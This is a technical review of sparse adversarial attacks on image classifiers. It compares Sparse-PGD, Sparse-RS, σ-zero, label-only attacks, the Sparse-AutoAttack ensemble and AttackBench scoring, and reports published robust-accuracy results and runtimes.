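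Their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 20 pixels support this. The projected version was stronger on all four models trained for L∞ robustness, leaving robust accuracy 5 to 7 points lower than the unprojected version did. The unprojected version was stronger on three of the four models trained for L2 robustness, but by at most 1.5 points. On an undefended model at a budget of 10 pixels, the projected version left 0.5% of images correctly classified and the unprojected version left 7.7%. The projected version is probably the better choice for anyone who can run only one.

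### Why the restarts matter

Scores solve only part of the lock-in problem. The mask changes only when two scores change order, and a pixel with a very high score is hard to remove because the sigmoid is almost flat there. Its slope at a score of 5 is about 1/38 of its slope at 0, so even strong evidence against the pixel barely lowers its score. Random restarts free the attack by replacing the scores while keeping the values in p, whereas *Location Matters* resets both.

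Zhong and Liu added the parts of Sparse-PGD one at a time, using the projected version on a CIFAR-10 model trained for L1 robustness:

| Version of the attack | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels |
|---|---|
| PGD₀ without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate values and mask | 58.0% |
| Continuous scores added | 33.9% |
| Random restarts added | 18.1% |

Separating values from positions, by itself, weakened the attack. It helped only when combined with the continuous scores, and restarts then cut the remaining robust accuracy by almost half. Restarts probably help PGD₀ as well. When Zhong and Liu gave it five restarts and also aimed it at nine specific wrong classes, robust accuracy on the same model fell to 37.1%, still about twice the robust accuracy under Sparse-PGD.

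The settings mattered little on this model. Robust accuracy stayed between 18.1% and 21.0% when either step size varied from a quarter to four times its default, and between 18.1% and 18.5% with restarts after 1 to 10 unchanged steps. Zhong and Liu also tried the adaptive step size, momentum and DLR loss that work well in AutoAttack, but found no benefit for L0.

### Rows, patches and other shapes

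Zhong and Liu extended Sparse-PGD to structured perturbations, in which the attacker changes whole groups of pixels. The attack keeps a score for each possible group and selects the k groups with the highest scores. It then converts the resulting group mask into an ordinary pixel mask.

When the groups are rows, a 32 × 32 image has 32 scores, and selecting a row switches on all its pixels. For 5 × 5 patches, there are 28 × 28 = 784 scores, one for each position where a patch fits in the image. The attack places a patch at every selected position and caps the mask at 1 where patches overlap. To update a group's score, it adds up the gradients of all the pixels the group covers. The patch can have any shape, such as a star or a letter, and a one-pixel patch gives the original attack. Zhong and Liu also limit the size of each change in some tests, which produces something like a faint watermark.

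The budget k now counts groups. Overlapping patches can waste some of it, because fewer patches might cover the same pixels. In simulations with 3 × 3 patches on CIFAR-10, the waste was under 5% for budgets of fewer than five patches.

Grouping pixels makes it much easier to choose positions. There are only 784 ways to place one 5 × 5 patch and about 405,000 ways to choose two places for 3 × 3 patches, compared with 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 separate pixels. More of the difficulty is in finding good pixel values, as with L∞ attacks, and Zhong and Liu found that this needs much smaller steps. They reduced α from 0.25 to 0.0125 and restarted after 50 unchanged steps instead of three. With these settings, one model that they had trained against scattered changes had a robust accuracy of 26.7% against a single 5 × 5 patch. Changing only α back to 0.25, the default for scattered pixels, raised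 this to 58.1%, making the model look more than twice as robust.

ATOS, the attack in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, doesn't require the shape to be specified in advance. It slides a small window across the image and penalises the number of windows that contain a change. With 4 × 4 windows that move one pixel at a time, a single changed pixel away from the edge falls inside 16 windows. Two changed pixels fall inside 32 windows if they are far apart but only 20 if they are side by side, so the penalty favours clusters.

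ATOS starts with a very smooth version of its count and makes it stricter in stages. It then rounds the image to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, which turns tiny changes into exact zeros. If the rounded image no longer fools the model, ATOS gives more weight to causing an error and starts again. Because it has no preset budget, its 100% success rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet can't be compared with success rates at a fixed k.

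### What the attacks cost

Zhong and Liu timed the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 20 pixels, using an NVIDIA Tesla V100 graphics processor and batches of 500 images. The model, sTRADES, was one that they had trained with Sparse-PGD. The step limits below follow from the settings they list for each attack:

| Attack | Most steps per image | Time for 1,000 images | Time per 1,000 steps |
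|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 10,000 | 42 min | 4.2 min |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 10,000 | 45 min | 4.5 min |
| SAIF | 3,000 | 122 min | 41 min |
| PGD₀ | 15,000 | 750 min | 50 min |

The model resisted most of the attacks, so few runs would have ended early. Sparse-PGD was about 18 times as fast as PGD₀ overall, but little of that gap comes from the number of steps. Most of it comes from the time per step, which is surprising because the main work is the same. Each step of either attack runs the model forwards once and computes one gradient. PGD₀ also has to rank the pixels, but so does Sparse-PGD. The difference may therefore have more to do with the code than with the algorithms. (SAIF has a better excuse, since it may have to run the model several times to find a step that improves the loss.)

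Other measurements also suggest that runtime depends on the code and settings. Croce and Hein needed only 0.19 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for 10 runs of 20 steps. On ImageNet, *SAIF* reports 1.46 seconds per image for a version of PGD₀ and 15 seconds for the SAIF attack, whereas SAIF was the faster of the two in Zhong and Liu's timings.

Sparse-PGD's more useful advantage is that it finds strong perturbations in few steps, so Zhong and Liu can use it in adversarial training with only 20 steps per batch.

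## When does random search beat gradients, and what does Sparse-AutoAttack add?

Sparse-PGD does badly on some of the models that Zhong and Liu trained with it. Sparse-RS, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, fools these models on many more images without computing gradients. Sparse-AutoAttack runs both attacks.

Sparse-RS is a black-box attack that uses the model's score for each class. Some other black-box attacks see only the predicted label.

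### From one pixel to several

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, limited the attacker to changing a single pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible changes. Su and colleagues searched them with differential evolution, which gradually improves a population of candidate solutions.

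The attack starts with 400 candidates, as the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) explains. Each candidate consists of two coordinates and three colour values. The attack combines three existing candidates, a, b and c, into a new one:

new = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

If a, b and c are at positions (10, 12), (20, 16) and (14, 8), the new candidate is at (13, 16). Its colour comes from the same formula. The new candidate replaces an older one if it gives the correct class a lower probability. The candidates are far apart at first, so the search makes large jumps, and the jumps shrink as the candidates gather around promising pixels. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) notes that this is a simple form of the method, with a fixed factor of 0.5 and no crossover (mixing values from old and new candidates).

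Su and colleagues found that changing one pixel could push 68.36% of the images in Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and 16.04% of ImageNet images, into at least one wrong class. The attack succeeded less often on the original CIFAR-10 images than on Kaggle's version; *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives success rates of 22.6% to 35.2% for three networks on the original images.

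CornerSearch, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same 2019 paper as PGD₀, extends the search to several pixels. It uses only the eight "corner" colours, in which each channel is either 0 or 1. This leaves 8,192 possible one-pixel changes on CIFAR-10, few enough to test them all. CornerSearch ranks them by their effect on the model's scores, then tries random combinations of the highest-ranked ones.

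The ranking can exclude pixels that have an effect only in combination. In the four-input example from earlier, x₁ and x₂ have no effect on their own, so they would come last. CornerSearch also needs many queries on large images. Ranking the pixels of a 224 × 224 image takes 401,408. In the *Sparse-RS* tests, CornerSearch used about 600,000 queries per image to attack an undefended ImageNet model with a budget of 50 pixels, and the model misclassified 82.0% of the images. Sparse-RS raised this to 98.2% with at most 10,000 queries per image.

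### How Sparse-RS works

Sparse-RS searches over pixels and colours at the same time:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random corner colour.
2. Restore some of the changed pixels to their original colours. Choose the same number of new pixels at random and give each a random corner colour.
3. Run the model on the result. If the loss is lower than before, keep the new image. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
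4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model is wrong or the query limit runs out.

The loss here is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is negative when the model misclassifies the image. The attack needs no projection because every image it tries is within the budget. It can't recolour a changed pixel directly, because step 2 gives new colours only to pixels that were unchanged.

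One setting, α, controls how many pixels the attack swaps in step 2. The attack starts by swapping a share α/2 of the k pixels. In a run of 10,000 queries, it lowers this share after 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, until it reaches α/20. It always swaps at least one pixel. Zhong and Liu use α = 0.8, so with k = 20 the attack swaps 8 pixels at first, 4 after 50 queries, 3 after 200, 2 after 1,000 and 1 after 4,000. If the query limit is higher, the schedule stretches in proportion.

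Large swaps explore widely, and small ones refine what the attack has found. *Sparse-RS* compared this schedule with swaps of a constant size. Small constant swaps still fooled the model on most images but typically needed more queries, while very large ones fooled it on fewer images. With the full schedule and a budget of 150 pixels, the attack fooled an undefended ImageNet model on every image the model had classified correctly, using a median of 25 queries.

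### Why random swaps can be enough

Large swaps can also find changes that work only together. Suppose Sparse-RS has set x₃ and x₄ to 1 in the four-input example, which lowers the score to 0.3. Replacing either one with x₁ or x₂ would raise the score, so the attack rejects every swap of one input. If it swaps two at once, the only inputs left are x₁ and x₂, and it has a one in four chance of setting both to 1 and succeeding.

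In a CIFAR-10 image, a swap of 8 pixels has only about a one in a million chance of including a particular pair of pixels in a particular combination of colours. Sparse-RS therefore depends on many different sets of pixels being able to fool the model.

*Sparse-RS* makes this precise for a linear classifier with d yes-or-no inputs. If the attack swaps one input at a time, the expected number of queries before all k of its changes are among the m most damaging is:

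(d − k) · k · [1/(k·m) + 1/((k − 1)(m − 1)) + … + 1/(1·(m − k + 1))]

With d = 1,024 and k = 20, random swaps take about 32,000 queries to find the best 20 changes, but only about 850 to find any 20 of the best 100. This is not impressive on a linear classifier, where testing each input once would reveal the exact best set after about 1,024 queries. That shortcut fails on a neural network, but random swaps still work there if enough sets are good.

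The paper also includes one of the few tests of sparse attacks outside images. The target was an Android malware detector. The attacker could add up to 80 or 160 features to a malicious app but could not remove any, so that the app would keep working. Sparse-RS did better than black-box versions of JSMA and PGD₀, mainly when queries were limited.

Later score-based attacks use other search methods. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists methods that rearrange existing pixels, choose replacement pixels by Bayesian search (which uses earlier results to decide what to try next), or train a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the replacements.

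### Attacks that see only the label

Without scores, an attack has no loss to guide it. Most label-only sparse attacks therefore start from an image the model already misclassifies and restore as much of the original as they can.

Pointwise restores values one at a time and keeps each restoration if the model is still wrong. SparseEvo uses an evolutionary search to decide which changes to keep (Vo et al., 2022, *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*).

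*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) restores values in groups. Each group contains between 0.1% and 0.4% of the values that are still changed, so the groups get smaller as the attack proceeds. A small neural network chooses the group size and the order in which to test groups. It can start, for example, with the smallest changes or with values that the attack has often restored successfully in other groups. The network learns from one image to the next by reinforcement learning.

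The table shows the median number of channel values that each attack changed on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and an ImageNet ResNet-50. The label-only attacks had between 500 and 20,000 queries, depending on the task. The figures come from rounded percentages, so the ImageNet ones are approximate.

| Attack | Uses | CIFAR-10, any wrong label | CIFAR-10, chosen label | ImageNet, any wrong label | ImageNet, chosen label |
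|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Label | 18 | 687 | 240 | 99,000 |
| SparseEvo | Label | 66 | 56 | 350 | 1,050 |
| RLGPA | Label | 8 | 26 | 60 | 510 |
| PGD₀ | Gradients | 21 | 48 | 75 | 560 |
| σ-zero | Gradients | 4 | 11 | 15 | 135 |

RLGPA changed slightly fewer values than PGD₀ on ImageNet, but two to four times as many as σ-zero on every task. SparseEvo is clearly no longer competitive with the best white-box attacks, though Vo et al. described it as competitive with those of its time. It did far better than RLGPA at reaching a chosen label on CIFAR-10, even with half the queries.

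The learning in RLGPA may matter less than its name suggests. In one comparison, the full method changed a median of 24.5 values, while a version that always used the record of past restorations with one fixed group size changed 25.5, a difference that Zhou and colleagues found was not significant. Regrouping the remaining values as the attack proceeded mattered much more. Without it, the median rose to 128.

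*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) extended label-only attacks from classification to models that label every pixel of a street scene. With about 1,000 queries, its attack cut one model's mean overlap with the correct regions from 0.80 to 0.10. The attack changed 3.3% of the pixels, a larger share than the 20-pixel budget allows on CIFAR-10.

### A black-box attack on an open model

Black-box attacks are also useful when the tester has full access to the model. Schott and colleagues, who introduced Pointwise, built two MNIST classifiers called ABS and Binary ABS. Each prediction involves 50 steps of gradient descent and 1,000 repetitions, so differentiating the whole process takes too much computation. RobustBench excludes models like these for the same reason.

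Schott and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 69% for ABS and 77% for Binary ABS, using the Pointwise attack with a budget of 12 pixels. In *Sparse-RS*, the random-search attack lowered these figures to 45% and 49%, using five restarts of 10,000 queries each. CornerSearch, with 50,000 queries, left robust accuracy at 71% and 72%. The test used only 100 images, so each figure could be off by several points, but that doesn't explain drops of 24 and 28 points.

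### Gradient masking at 20 pixels

The ABS models make gradients expensive. Zhong and Liu found ordinary networks whose gradients are cheap to compute but misleading. They tested CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 20 pixels and gave Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD 10,000 iterations each. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent:

| Model | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
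|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES (trained with Sparse-PGD) | 86.1 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| sAT (trained with Sparse-PGD) | 78.0 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Trained with PGD₀ | 56.0 | 9.9 | 21.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Trained for L∞ | 21.4 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Trained for L2 | 17.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| Trained for L1 | 39.8 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 16.9 |

Testing with gradient attacks alone would overestimate the robust accuracy of sTRADES by about 20 points and that of sAT by almost 40. By Carlini and colleagues' standard, this is strong evidence of gradient masking.

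The model trained with PGD₀ has a robust accuracy of 56.0% when tested with PGD₀, but only 2.4% under the full ensemble. It had mainly learned to resist PGD₀, which is a weak attack. Most of the gap is not due to a limit of gradient attacks in general, because the projected version of Sparse-PGD also uses gradients and already lowers accuracy to 9.9%.

Zhong and Liu attribute the masking to the non-convex budget. They argue that when an attack projects its result back into the budget, the actual change often differs a lot from the direction of the gradient. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that isolates this effect, and it can't be the whole explanation. The budget is equally non-convex for every model in the table, yet Sparse-PGD beats Sparse-RS on the models trained for L1 and L2.

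Other results suggest that the problem lies more in choosing the pixels than in choosing their colours. When the attacker could change a single 5 × 5 patch of sTRADES's input instead of 20 scattered pixels, the projected version of Sparse-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 26.7%, compared with 56.4% for Sparse-RS, so the model's gradients were quite useful when there were few positions to choose from. Training with Sparse-PGD doesn't always cause gradient masking either, since Sparse-PGD still did better than random search on models trained against its patch attacks.

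Other gradient attacks also work better on some of these models. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SAIF reduced the sAT model's robust accuracy to 69.0%, while Sparse-PGD reduced it only to about 78%. SAIF had no such advantage on CIFAR-10. σ-zero did much better on two of the L0-trained CIFAR-10 models after Cinà and colleagues changed its settings. So these models probably interfere with particular attacks more than they hide all useful gradients.

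A researcher could test this by taking the pixels that Sparse-RS changed in its successful attacks on sTRADES and letting a gradient attack choose only their colours. If the gradient attack usually succeeded, the hard part would be finding the pixels. If it usually failed, the gradients would be misleading even for the colours.

### Where gradients win

With fewer than about 1,000 iterations, Sparse-PGD did much better than Sparse-RS on most of the models that Zhong and Liu tested. When they used Sparse-RS for adversarial training, with the same 20 iterations per batch as Sparse-PGD, the resulting models had almost no robustness. Random search is therefore useful for testing L0 robustness but not, so far, for training robust models.

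Gradient attacks also have an advantage on large images. When Sparse-RS swaps one pixel at a time on CIFAR-10 with k = 20, it has 160,640 possible swaps, counting the eight colours. On a 224 × 224 image with k = 200 there are about 80 million, and a limit of 10,000 queries covers almost none of them. Zhong and Liu tested this on traffic signs enlarged to that size, with a budget of 600 pixels. An undefended model kept 18.0% robust accuracy against Sparse-RS and 0.3% against Sparse-PGD.

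The Sparse-PGD paper says that its attack also does much better on ImageNet-100, but this depends on the model. On a model trained with PGD₀, the projected version of Sparse-PGD left 1.8% robust accuracy, while Sparse-RS left 6.8%. On the sAT model, Sparse-RS was stronger by more than 16 points, so gradient masking can outweigh the effect of image size.

A larger pixel budget generally helps Sparse-PGD more than Sparse-RS. On the L∞ model in the table, Sparse-RS was ahead of the projected version of Sparse-PGD by 3.5 points at 10 pixels and 0.6 at 20. On the L1 model, Sparse-PGD's lead grew from 3.9 to 7.1 points. This pattern does not hold for the models trained with Sparse-PGD, where random search was far ahead at both budgets.

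### What Sparse-AutoAttack runs

Since no single attack is best on every model, Zhong and Liu combined three attacks in Sparse-AutoAttack. It runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations with fixed settings. As in AutoAttack, each attack skips the images that an earlier one has broken.

Sparse-AutoAttack also follows AutoAttack in ending with a black-box attack. But Zhong and Liu left out the adaptive step size, momentum and DLR loss, which hadn't helped Sparse-PGD. They also left out targeted attacks, because they found that an untargeted attack did better with the same total number of gradient computations. And Sparse-AutoAttack has no minimum-norm attack like AutoAttack's FAB.

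On 14 defended CIFAR-10 models tested at 20 pixels, robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack was at most 1.8 points lower than under the best single attack in the ensemble. Its main advantage is that nobody has to know beforehand which attack will work best.

### Is it strong enough to be a standard?

Sparse-AutoAttack is fast enough to be practical. It took 148 minutes to test sTRADES on 1,000 images with one GPU. At that rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 25 hours. sTRADES is slow to test because the two gradient attacks break few of its images and leave most for Sparse-RS. A weaker model would take much less time.

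A more serious problem is that the results for the most robust models depend almost entirely on Sparse-RS. Adding the two gradient attacks lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 points on sTRADES and not at all on sAT. Yet Zhong and Liu acknowledge that Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000 iterations. They did not run it longer because of the computation required.

The search was unfinished because, at k = 20, Sparse-RS swaps one pixel at a time for its last 6,000 queries, which is enough to try less than 4% of the 160,640 possible swaps from any one image. The 61.7% for sTRADES is therefore likely to fall with more queries or restarts, though nobody knows by how much. In the earlier AutoAttack example, extra restarts of Square Attack more than halved one model's robust accuracy. Running Sparse-RS on a few hundred images with 30,000 and 100,000 queries would give a good idea of the size of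 the drop.

Sparse-AutoAttack also doesn't include σ-zero, and adding it could lower the estimates further. σ-zero would be at a disadvantage because it minimises the number of changed values rather than changed pixels, but any success with at most 20 changed values would also fit a 20-pixel budget. The harder problem is that σ-zero's default settings fail on some L0-trained models, so a standard would need settings that work on all of them.

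Another weakness is that all three attacks use the cross-entropy loss. Zhong and Liu chose it even for Sparse-RS, which originally used the gap between scores. On a model with very large scores, like the one in the earlier DLR example, the cross-entropy and its gradient could both round to zero on every image the model classifies correctly. Sparse-PGD would then have no direction to follow, and Sparse-RS would reject every swap that didn't immediately cause an error. AutoAttack includes the DLR loss to guard against this kind of model, although that loss may not have helped on the models Zhong and Liu tested. Restoring the original loss in Sparse-RS would probably bring back much of that protection without extra computation.

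## How are sparse attacks compared with one another?

Testers can't directly compare the published success rates of σ-zero, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS because the papers measured different things. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues attribute this problem, across all norms, to three practices: researchers attack different models and score the results differently, software libraries contain rewritten attacks that weren't checked against the original code, and some attacks get far more computation than others. With sparse attacks, researchers also disagree about what counts as one change.

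### Why published results rarely line up

These are the settings behind five sets of L0 results:

| Source of the results | Images | Unit | Budget k | Computation and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN paper | 1,000 from CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | Values | None; median reported | A dozen runs per image, best one kept |
| *Sparse-RS*, ABS models | 100 from MNIST (28 × 28) | Pixels | 12 | 5 runs of 10,000 queries |
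| σ-zero paper | 10,000 each from MNIST and CIFAR-10; 1,000 from ImageNet | Values | 24, 50 and 100; on ImageNet, 100 and 150 | 1,000 steps, default settings |
| Sparse-PGD paper | CIFAR-10; 1,000 images in the timing test | Pixels | 20 | 10,000 iterations per attack, fixed settings |
| AttackBench | 10,000 from CIFAR-10; 5,000 from ImageNet | Values | None; whole curve scored | 2,000 passes through the model, default settings |

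Measuring a budget in pixels rather than values can greatly change a comparison. To compare σ-zero with Sparse-PGD at 20 pixels, the matching budget for σ-zero is somewhere between 20 and 60 values. On C3, the L1-trained CIFAR-10 model from earlier, σ-zero succeeded on 38.7% of images at 24 values and 73.0% at 50. Its success rate is therefore at most 38.7% if 20 pixels are counted as 20 values, and at least 73.0% if they are counted as 60.

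Which attack looks better can also depend on the budget. On C1, a model trained for L∞ robustness, Sparse-RS, which uses random search, succeeded on 72.5% of images at 24 values, while the better version of Sparse-PGD, which uses gradients, succeeded on 66.4%. Sparse-PGD was ahead by 91.1% to 86.6% at 50 values and by 99.8% to 94.3% at 100.

Papers on minimum-norm attacks avoid choosing a budget by reporting the median number of changes. This median is the budget at which the attack has broken half of the images, and it can't be converted into a success rate at any other budget. It also depends heavily on tuning, as FMN's very different medians on C1 showed.

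### σ-zero against the fixed-budget attacks

The most direct comparison so far comes from the σ-zero paper, where Cinà and colleagues tested their attack alongside PGD₀, Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD on 18 models. They used σ-zero as if it were a fixed-budget attack. It stopped as soon as it found a perturbation within the budget that caused an error, and any larger perturbation counted as a failure. They ran the other attacks separately at each budget.

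Every gradient attack had 1,000 steps, each with one forward pass (running the model) and one backward pass (computing the gradient). Sparse-RS had 2,000 queries, because it needs only forward passes. The table gives the success rate in per cent at 24 values, or 100 values on ImageNet:

| Model | PGD₀ | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
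| M2 (MNIST, adversarially trained) | 61.9 | 98.9 | 67.9 | 62.3 | 98.1 |
| C1 (CIFAR-10, trained for L∞) | 38.2 | 72.5 | 66.4 | 66.3 | 77.1 |
| C2 (CIFAR-10, trained for L2) | 32.4 | 59.2 | 58.9 | 64.8 | 75.1 |
| C3 (CIFAR-10, trained for L1) | 23.0 | 30.9 | 31.8 | 36.2 | 38.7 |
| C4 (CIFAR-10, trained for L1) | 34.4 | 49.4 | 50.4 | 55.9 | 55.7 |
| C5 (CIFAR-10, undefended) | 68.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 99.2 |
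| I4 (ImageNet, trained for L∞) | not run | 45.9 | 66.3 | 66.0 | 78.8 |

Cinà and colleagues' main MNIST and CIFAR-10 results cover six models at three budgets, or 18 combinations. σ-zero had the highest success rate in 12 of them, tied for it in two and trailed in four: on M2 at 24 values, where Sparse-RS was ahead, and on C4 at all three budgets. On any ordinary reading, these results don't support their statement that σ-zero won in 17 of 18 configurations and lost only on C4.

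Perhaps "configurations" means the 18 models. At each model's smallest budget, σ-zero led on 13 models and trailed on M2, C4, C5, C6 and C7. The count is 17 only if it includes every model where σ-zero was best, or tied for best, for at least one budget.

The miscount makes little difference to the overall result. Over all 48 combinations of model and budget, σ-zero led in 34, tied in six and trailed in eight. It never trailed by more than 1.9 percentage points, while its largest lead was 12.5 points, on I4. It led in all 12 ImageNet comparisons. If only one of these attacks can be run, σ-zero is the best choice for most models of this kind, at least when attacks run for 1,000 steps and sparsity is measured by counting changed values.

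That advice depends on the number of steps, because random search keeps improving for longer. On C3 at 24 values, σ-zero led Sparse-RS by 7.8 points with 1,000 steps to Sparse-RS's 2,000 queries. The lead fell to 2.6 points with five times as many of each, and to 0.6 with ten times as many. On C1, Sparse-RS overtook σ-zero with five times as many steps and queries. At the larger budget of 50 values, σ-zero's lead on C3 also shrank, but only from 27 points to 13.

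A limit of 2,000 queries is low for Sparse-RS, which gets 10,000 in Sparse-AutoAttack. Cinà and colleagues chose it because the *Sparse-RS* paper suggests it as a lower bound for convergence. They also note that Sparse-RS isn't a direct competitor, since it works without gradients. That distinction is fair to Sparse-RS as an algorithm, but a tester with full access to a model only wants to know which attack breaks more images.

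The comparison probably also favours σ-zero because every attack changed channel values independently, as σ-zero does by design. Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS normally change whole pixels. Zhong and Liu chose Sparse-PGD's step sizes for pixels, and a mask over 3,072 channel values may need different ones. A test in pixels would disadvantage σ-zero instead.

The attacks' speed depended on the model. On C1 at 24 values, σ-zero took an average of 0.29 seconds per image, Sparse-RS 0.36 and Sparse-PGD 0.41. PGD₀ took 0.78 because it used all 2,000 of its passes on every image. On the undefended model C5, the projected version of Sparse-PGD needed about 20 passes per image, while σ-zero needed about 220, so Sparse-PGD is a good attack to run first on a model that may be weak.

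### The order changes on L0-trained models

None of the 18 models had learned to resist L0 attacks specifically. The σ-zero team later added two that had, both of them CIFAR-10 models trained by Zhong and Liu's group. σ-zero's failure there with its default settings is familiar from its medians. The fixed-budget comparison shows how the other attacks did on the same two models, again as success rates in per cent:

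| Attack | First model: 24 values | 50 values | 100 values | Second model: 24 values | 50 values | 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero, default settings | 12.4 | 15.9 | 30.4 | 18.5 | 21.3 | 28.8 |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 13.6 | 17.1 | 30.1 | 24.5 | 34.4 | 59.9 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 15.9 | 21.4 | 32.7 | 22.8 | 26.6 | 34.1 |
| Sparse-RS | 28.1 | 41.9 | 58.5 | 51.6 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
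| FMN, default settings | 39.6 | 74.8 | not reported | 48.3 | 78.2 | not reported |
| σ-zero, adjusted settings | 44.8 | 85.1 | 99.8 | 54.6 | 90.1 | 99.9 |

σ-zero was the weakest attack on both models at budgets of 24 and 50 values with its default settings, but the strongest at every budget with the adjusted settings described earlier. The comparison is uneven because the σ-zero team adjusted only their own attack, apparently after seeing it fail. Sparse-PGD might also improve with settings chosen for these two models.

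FMN ran with default settings, so its results are harder to dismiss. With a budget of 50 values, it broke the first model on 74.8% of images, compared with 41.9% for Sparse-RS. Because FMN is a fairly simple gradient attack, its success is further evidence that these models still have useful gradients, which Sparse-PGD and σ-zero's default settings fail to exploit.

This is a problem for Sparse-AutoAttack, which contains neither FMN nor σ-zero and relies on Sparse-RS for models of this type. The figures would not be exactly the same under Sparse-AutoAttack, because it counts pixels and gives each attack ten times as many steps (for Sparse-RS, five times as many queries). But any FMN or σ-zero success with at most 20 changed values would count there too. Adding FMN to the ensemble would take little extra compute, and these results suggest it would help most on the models whose current estimates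 are least certain.

Nobody outside the σ-zero team seems to have compared σ-zero with Sparse-AutoAttack, and the team compared it only with the ensemble's members, one at a time. Those comparisons can't show whether σ-zero is stronger than the full ensemble, because the ensemble's success rate depends on how much its members' successes overlap. If three attacks each break 60% of the images, together they could break anywhere from 60% to 100%. The RLGPA paper independently tested σ-zero and found that it needed the fewest changes, but the other gradient-based attack in that test was PGD₀, not Sparse-AutoAttack.

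### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench runs every attack under the same conditions to try to remove differences in models, metrics and computation. It ranks implementations of attacks, so two libraries' versions of FMN are separate entries. It covers gradient-based attacks for which any wrong label counts as a success.

The benchmark places each model inside a wrapper that counts forward and backward passes. An attack may use 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. After that, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but gets no more information about the model. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation found during the run, because many attack programs return the last one they tried, which may be worse than an earlier one.

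Fixed-budget attacks don't minimize the number of changes, so Cinà and colleagues run each one up to ten times per image with different budgets. For L0, they start with a budget of k = 100, halve k after a success and double it after a failure, then search between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that succeeded. For example, an attack that needs at least 13 changes succeeds at 100, 50 and 25, fails at 12, and then succeeds at 18, 15 and 13, for a total of seven runs.

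The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 200, or 100 gradient steps. A minimum-norm attack can use all 1,000 steps in a single search.

The score starts from the curve of robust accuracy against budget. A stronger attack pushes the curve down and leaves less area under it. For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found, and these perturbations together form a reference curve. The benchmark then calculates

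optimality = (ρ₀ · K − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ₀ · K − area under the reference curve)

where ρ₀ is the clean accuracy and K is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. Both areas stop at K. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1, and an attack that breaks nothing within K scores 0, because its curve stays at ρ₀ all the way. AttackBench calls this local optimality. Its average over several models is the global optimality, which determines the ranking.

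For L0, the area is the average number of changes needed to misclassify an image, with each image counting for at most K. An image that needs 8 changes stays correctly classified at every budget below 8, so it adds 8 divided by the number of images to the area.

For the five images from the start of the report, the fewest changes are 0, 3, 8, 15 and 40. K is 40, the clean accuracy is 0.8 and the area under the reference curve is 66/5 = 13.2. If an attack finds 0, 3, 25, 15 and 60 changes, the 60 counts as 40, so the area is 83/5 = 16.6. The score is then (32 − 16.6)/(32 − 13.2), or about 0.82.

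An attack can score high even when it makes many unnecessary changes. With a clean accuracy of 0.9, a K of 100, and areas of 20 for the reference and 30 for the attack, the score is (90 − 30)/(90 − 20) = 0.857. The attack needs 50% more changes than the reference on average, yet its score is only 0.143 below the perfect score of 1.

### σ-zero leads the L0 ranking

On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues tested the attacks on one undefended model and four defended ones. On ImageNet, they used one undefended model and three adversarially trained ones. These are the L0 scores in per cent, using the better of the two FMN implementations:

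| Attack | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, lowest and highest on one model | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 98.4 | 96.7 to 99.8 | 99.8 |
| FMN | 85.3 | 78.4 to 92.8 | 87.5 |
| VFGA | 80.2 | 66.9 to 94.3 | 71.2 |
| PGD₀ | 66.7 | 42.6 to 91.0 | 39.2 |
| PDPGD | 39.3 | 14.5 to 58.5 | 53.6 |

σ-zero came first on each of the five CIFAR-10 models. The order below it is less stable. VFGA was second on a model with a certified defence (one that comes with a mathematical guarantee), ahead of FMN by almost ten points. PGD₀ scored 91.0 on a model designed to obstruct gradients and 42.6 on an adversarially trained one. With only five models, swapping one or two could change the averages noticeably, though probably not first place.

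The benchmark also records how often each attack succeeds with no limit on the number of changes. Any attack should succeed nearly 100% of the time, since it may replace the whole image, so a lower rate is a sign of a fault. VFGA succeeded only 63.6% of the time on ImageNet. It was also the fastest of the five attacks, partly because it stops early and uses few backward passes.

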